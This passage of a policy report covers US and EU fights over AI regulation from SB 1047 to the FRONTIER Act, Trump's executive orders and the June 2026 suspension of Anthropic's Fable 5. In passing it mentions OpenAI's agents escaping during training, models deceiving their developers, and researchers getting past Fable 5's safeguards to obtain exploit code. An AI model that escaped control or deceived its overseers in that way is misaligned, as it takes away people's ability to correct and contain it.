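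The opponents' most alarming claim was false. Y Combinator organized a letter from startups warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The bill's perjury penalty applied to knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would have committed no crime. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the claim "flatly untrue." Andreessen Horowitz claimed more narrowly that a developer could be jailed for perjury for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to a new state agency. This was closer to the truth about early versions of the bill, but it omitted that the lie had to be deliberate. In August, Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and replaced the planned agency with a small board.

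Opponents also said the bill would hurt startups. *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital trade association NVCA, noted that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020 and warned that the bill could stifle innovation. But companies that spent less than the bill's thresholds had almost no duties under it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

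Indirect harm to startups was more plausible. Many startups build on models whose weights a larger company has published for free. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents feared developers would be liable for how customers used or modified their models. The bill's text partly supports that fear, because a developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on further training. However, the developer only had to take "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and its duty to be able to shut down a model covered only the copies it controlled. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for a company that publishes weights and can't see who uses them. Some companies might have stopped publishing their best models, and startups would have lost free access to new ones. Precautionary advocates would answer that nobody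 can recall published weights, so the law ought to make companies hesitate before publishing them.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also told Wiener that the bill would weaken America's lead in technology, and warned on its website that China would take over. The bill's text isn't enough to judge that forecast. A safety plan costs little compared with a $100 million training run, and the committee noted that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. But the ban on unreasonably risky releases could have cost developers much more if a court interpreted it strictly. Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch" was therefore fair for small companies but less so for the largest ones.

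The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is an argument for a broader law, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want.

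### The ten-year ban on state laws

The industry's allies in Washington then tried to block AI laws in every state at once. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. They proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones.

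State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the bill.

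The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once they knew they would lose. The policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the coalition against the ban was so broad because a general ban would have overridden every group's favorite law. Child-safety groups, unions and people worried about superintelligence could therefore all oppose it without agreeing on anything else.

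Trump kept trying, and in November he wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard," as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but that also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

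Meanwhile, California passed a milder law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must publish a simpler report. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

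SB 53 doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases or require a way to shut a model down. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the later amendments, the legislature also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke out in July 2026, so that clause would not have covered the incident, although another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might have.

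Accelerationists opposed SB 53 much less than they had opposed SB 1047. Leicht writes that they "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it. This suggests that they had objected to SB 1047 mainly because of its liability provisions and its limits on releases, and that they could accept a requirement to publish safety plans.

New York repeated the sequence within a single bill. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 and signed the act in December. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York did keep a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.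 (An accelerationist super PAC later campaigned against the act's author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.)

In both states, opponents of regulation failed to prevent a law but got most of what they wanted in it. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

### Trump's order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Only Congress, the courts or an agency with authority from Congress can override a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to leftover money from a federal program to build broadband networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or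 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, for a statement on state AI laws. The idea was that when a state makes a company alter truthful AI output, it forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A policy statement doesn't bind the courts, which would decide who is right.

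The first real test was Colorado's 2024 law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or whose loan to approve. The law required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required users to assess a system's likely effects. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

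The lawsuits probably helped, but they weren't the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025 after businesses complained. The order strengthened a campaign that was already working.

It had less effect elsewhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked him to veto it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's transparency bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's Republican leader on February 12. Four months later, Fiefia unseated a Republican state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, Broadband Breakfast reports. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session, according to Keith.

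The White House also needed a federal law to replace the state ones, and on March 20, 2026, it sent Congress a nonbinding framework requesting a "minimally burdensome" national standard. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after learning how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not state laws on how people use AI.

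*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the technology trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the president of the AFL-CIO objected to any attempt to "tie the hands of states." In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against other laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

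The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act or H.R. 9925, on July 23. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the California laws, but drops SB 1047's additional test of what a model cost to train. A developer's duties depend on its size, as the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)) sets out:

| Type of developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
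|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

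The last duty matters most because an ordinary audit checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with weak promises can pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organization must also judge whether a very large developer's measures are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The auditors would have to weigh benefits against risks much as Jones and Bostrom do, with the same shortage of reliable numbers.

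Developers would choose these organizations themselves, so they would be tempted to pick a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the government revoke an organization's license. But it also protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit willful misconduct, so their main reason to be strict would be to avoid losing their license.

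The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could have reached OpenAI's agents while they were still in training. The process has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
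2. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

Accelerationists have a legitimate complaint about the word "imminent." The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could argue that almost any serious risk is "present," even if the disaster is years away. Courts generally couldn't review the order until it became final. But the bill would also protect companies from improvised orders by forbidding every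 other federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

Precautionary advocates object to the threshold because the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a future model could be as dangerous as today's best ones and still fall below 10^26.

The bill's preemption clause was narrower than the June draft's. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still have protected minors and regulated businesses that use AI. But unlike the draft's clause, the bill's had no three-year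 limit, so it would have restricted states in those three areas for longer. Even so, Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the bill.

The terms changed again after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, under which state laws stricter than the federal one survive. This would defeat much of the original purpose, since a company would still have to follow the strictest state. It also raises the question of who decides which law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one. But a state law that is stricter about disclosure might make people less safe, for example by requiring a developer to publish security details that federal law lets it withhold and that could help hackers.

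By the start of December, the bill had not reached the House floor. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. At the December panel on preemption, Keith reports, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's Alan Butler expected a comprehensive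 federal law within a year.

### Is there a patchwork?

The industry's main argument throughout has been that companies can't reasonably follow a "patchwork" of differing state laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. The counts reflect legislative activity but don't measure the burden on companies, since only about 12 percent of the bills passed and a law against fake nude images counts as much as a law on training frontier models.

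CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he attributes to companies adopting AI faster. Federal taxes usually bring in around 17 percent of national output, so the economy would have to produce about $3.3 trillion more over the decade to generate that revenue, or nearly 1 percent of its expected output. The estimate therefore assumes that state AI laws would hold back that much growth, and the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. Federal revenue also doesn't measure what people would lose along with the state protections. If a biased program rejected a job applicant, for example, the applicant might stay unemployed while the company's tax bill stayed the same.

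CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better case with examples. Some state online safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. States may also define AI differently, so a product could be covered by one state's law but not another's. A large company can hire lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one might leave the state.

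Critics answer that states acted because Congress didn't. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies accountable. Butler, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, adds that courts already resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

For frontier models, the critics are right. The laws in California and New York are similar and mainly affect a few of the world's richest companies, which can follow the earliest deadline and the most demanding disclosure rule everywhere. The patchwork argument is much stronger for laws like Colorado's original act, which could affect any employer that used AI to screen applicants. Yet the FRONTIER Act would preempt frontier laws, the part of the patchwork that is easiest to comply with, and leave most laws on the use of AI alone. This may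 be one reason CCIA wasn't among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

In late 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Leicht separately proposed a deal. Congress would override many state AI laws, as accelerationists wanted, and in return pass federal safety rules for frontier models. Ball was willing to write the substance of SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought safety advocates would need more, such as light testing before release, since they already had SB 53.

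Leicht's main argument was that both camps were running out of time. He expected voters to care increasingly about jobs and children, and populists in both parties to take over the issue. Accelerationists and those who feared losing control of AI would then both have little influence, so he thought they should settle while they still could. He also warned safety advocates not to wait for a Democratic victory, because a partisan bill was unlikely to get through the Senate.

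The June draft was close to this deal. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill yet, largely because of its audits. But many safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed it because of the preemption. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow.

The safety groups' refusal got them better terms but no law. The July bill overrode fewer state laws, and the November version would leave the stricter ones in place. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would also have overridden some state laws. But the better the terms are for the safety groups, the less reason accelerationists have to agree, and the vote count in the Senate still favors a compromise. Whether waiting was wise depends on what the new Congress does and on whether a serious accident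 happens first. Leicht was right that refusing would cause delay, since no federal audit requirement existed when OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

### Europe's delay

The European Union had already passed a much broader law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Companies that sell systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or grading exams, must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer generally has to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents.

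The rules were due to take effect in stages. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026, with another year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the EU's technology laws. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products. The Commission had also wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to give mid-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had. The lawmakers also tightened the law in one respect, by adding a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

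The European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI partly because of industry pressure. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed the delay four months later. The Trump administration had also been attacking Europe's technology laws and threatening tariffs over them.

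The delay also had a practical reason. European standards bodies were far behind in writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and several governments had not yet named the regulators who would enforce the act. Companies can't easily show that they meet unfinished standards. These problems would justify a delay even if no company had lobbied for one, but they don't explain the Commission's proposal to drop the staff-training duty. Pressure probably better explains that proposal and the Commission's sudden change of mind.

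American accelerationists can claim little of the credit. The companies that gained most sell or use AI for hiring, lending and machinery, and many are European. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American AI developers, began on time in August 2025, although Meta refused to sign the voluntary code on how to comply with them. In June 2026, Transformer reported that the Commission had appointed a 60-member scientific panel, including Yoshua Bengio, to help enforce the act.

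## What did accelerationists do with power in the White House?

American accelerationists had more influence over President Trump than over any legislature. In 2025 they helped him repeal most of the federal government's AI safety policy. In 2026, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model led his administration to rebuild part of that policy. That June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, although Congress had passed no safety law.

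### Deregulation in 2025

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies training the largest models had to share certain safety test results with the government, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

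The repeal changed less in practice than it seemed to. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and those agreements didn't depend on the order.

David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to late March 2026. He believed that any federal regulation would hurt American companies and help China, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). He complained of a "doomer industrial complex," and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." Vice President JD Vance had made a similar charge that February. He told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to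 be won by hand-wringing about safety," and, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

Large companies do sometimes seek rules that only they can afford to follow, but that charge doesn't fit Anthropic's record well. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which include Anthropic but almost none of the startups that might compete with it.

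In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. A month later, Trump released his AI Action Plan. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure and leading in international AI diplomacy. The plan described a race for "global dominance" and called for removing rules that hold companies back. It also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and directed CAISI to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. The administration therefore kept a small team of model testers, and it needed them within a year.

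Accelerationists got most of what they wanted from the White House in 2025. Federal officials imposed no new safety duties on developers, and in December Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In spring 2026, Trump officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

### From Mythos to a canceled ceremony

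Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected companies, about 50 at first, so they could fix their software. The $100 million program was called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in the leaders of large financial firms to discuss the danger, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

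The administration soon began to decide who could use the model. On April 30 it blocked an expansion of Glasswing, as Lee (2026) notes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. Anthropic had wanted to expand it to 120 companies. Officials cited security. According to Platformer, they also worried that Anthropic would lack the computing power to serve government users, which Anthropic denied. Kahn describes the arrangement as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined the expansion of its access program less closely.

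On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The next day Kevin Hassett compared the coming process to drug approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Government departments were also competing to run the tests. Commerce wanted to keep the job at CAISI, the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves, and Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos from the Treasury.

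They eventually agreed on a draft order, and the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who teach law, reconstruct the day in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Sacks, who had left his post two months earlier, called Trump without telling other officials and "derailed it," as one of them put it. He had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI, also called Trump.

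These accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials and don't fully agree. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites reports that Trump canceled because the most prominent chief executives couldn't come. But in public he gave a reason very close to Sacks's, saying the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Another source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted," although Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for it.

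Sacks's main fear was that a voluntary review would become compulsory, perhaps under another president. The draft explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement, but that wouldn't bind a later president, so his fear was reasonable. Canceling the order offered little protection, though, because a later president could write a stricter one anyway.

### What the June 2 order required

Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The signed order adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, and it gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days.

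| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the National Security Agency (NSA) designates for their hacking ability | Same as the draft |
| Developer's duty | Report on training and share safety test results | None, but may offer the model for testing | Same as the draft |
| Timing | Continuing reports, with no wait before release | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners get access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access |
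| Enforcement | Criminal penalties for willfully refusing to report | None | None |

Biden's order required companies to hand over information but not the model itself, and it didn't let officials delay a release. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), asks for more, but compliance is voluntary, so a developer can grant access for only one day, or not take part at all, without breaking any rule. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if testers find something alarming.

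The order also covers fewer risks than Biden's did. The NSA's classified test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. News reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order sets no criteria for choosing the partners and no deadline for giving everyone else access. A small software company that competes with a trusted partner could therefore wait months for a tool its rival already has.

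Most of the order concerns defense, and this part resembles Vitalik Buterin's d/acc more than regulation. The order created a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also told officials to help get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the institutions that Mythos endangered most. But it provided no new money and only asked the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that find flaws.

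### Did the accelerationists win?

CSIS, a foreign policy think tank, concluded that accelerationists "still rule the roost." It noted that the largest developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. It also saw the delay as evidence that a few technology executives could hold up a presidential policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein had reached a similar conclusion about the canceled draft, writing that voluntary cooperation had become the most this administration would accept, when it should have been the minimum.

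Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works at BGR, thought Sacks had "won the battle" but "lost the war," because Trump signed "practically the same document" 12 days later. The government would still define which models were dangerous and help decide who got them first. Klare also thinks the administration has become more cautious, and cites a June 6 presidential memorandum that requires rigorous testing of AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

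These writers disagree mostly about what to compare the order with. It was a victory for accelerationists compared with the licensing system that Hassett had described in May, but a defeat compared with Vance's speech in Paris, since the NSA now had the job of identifying dangerous models. CSIS is right about legal duties, because the order gave developers no new ones. But accelerationists had also argued that the dangers were largely invented, and they lost that argument inside the government.

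The memorandum is weaker evidence of caution than Klare suggests, because it also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and lets them drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. The supplier clause followed a dispute in February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Although the administration would not itself require a safety test, it punished Anthropic for setting these safety conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk," which largely barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

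### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted organizations received. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

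At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

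The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models. If so, switching off Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers did agree that the safeguards were very strong.

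Officials had to stretch export law to cover the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited powers to control new technologies essential to national security and to stop goods from reaching foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

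Negotiation ended the dispute before any court ruled on it. On June 26, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks.

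In June, the government shut down a leading commercial model within hours, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models. It did so without a published standard, a hearing or a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would also allow suspensions, but with time limits, a hearing and court review. An accelerationist who fears arbitrary officials should prefer the Act to the kind of shutdown that took place in June.

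Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on May 26 that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. The suspension of Fable 5 largely supports their warning, but the draft order might not have prevented it. Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model's safeguards for weeks before the release, much as the order envisaged, and Commerce suspended the model anyway. Companies would have needed binding limits on officials as well as a testing process.

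Export law is also a poor tool for making AI safe. It distinguishes users by nationality, so the letter's terms did not bar an American criminal from using Fable 5. Export law also does not obviously apply to an accident inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents a month later, because nobody exported anything.

Just Security argues that such episodes are typical of Trump, who governs by controlling access to something valuable and then rewarding allies or punishing enemies. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes that a reasonable suspicion. The request to OpenAI suggests that the June action was not only revenge, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. But companies can't easily tell safety policy from favoritism when officials don't have to give reasons. Trump seemed content with this arrangement. In September he cited the government's existing "CRIMINAL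 and REGULATORY power" over AI companies as a reason not to add more, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026).

### "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence"

Trump spent much of the autumn trying to rename artificial intelligence. He told the United Nations on September 22 that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies began to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI." In early November he posted that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it, as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported.

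Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and the post seems to have been mainly about data centers, though out of context it sounds like support for building machines far better than humans at nearly everything. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that the new name makes the dangerous technology seem normal and shifts the question from whether to build it to how to win. The name also makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on every chatbot, which suits the bill's opponents.

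His fullest statement came on November 19, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation." Veja's Brazilian report, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, has him opposing "globalist" regulation, a wording that better fits his complaints about global supervision. The difference matters because a president who opposes only global regulation could still sign an American safety law. But he also rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

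Domestic policy had changed little by early December. In October, Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the government's work and keep America ahead. Developers still had no general federal duty to test their models or report on them.

Policy toward China changed more, toward both cooperation and tighter restrictions. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Bessent said they also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new agreement as applying to "major" military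 operations and mentioned no way to check compliance. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Accelerationists in Washington have used the same argument against nearly every rule, including the draft that Trump canceled in May. If America slows down, they argue, China will take the lead and keep it. Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The argument counts against a particular rule only if the race has a decisive winner, the rule slows American companies enough to matter, and China is unwilling to accept a similar limit.

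The strongest argument for a decisive winner is the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival when AI makes its research ten times faster. It could do five years' worth of ordinary research before the rival reached the same point. A government with that advantage might be able to break into its enemies' computers and disable their weapons.

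Leads in technology have usually been less decisive than this. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI methods also spread quickly. The Internet Governance Project lists three Chinese models with downloadable weights launched in summer 2026, and reports that businesses adopted one of them because it was cheap. It doubts that there is a national race, because it regards AI as a global market in which American and Chinese companies supply each other's customers. Armies and spies use AI too, so this view goes too far, but it describes most commercial uses well.

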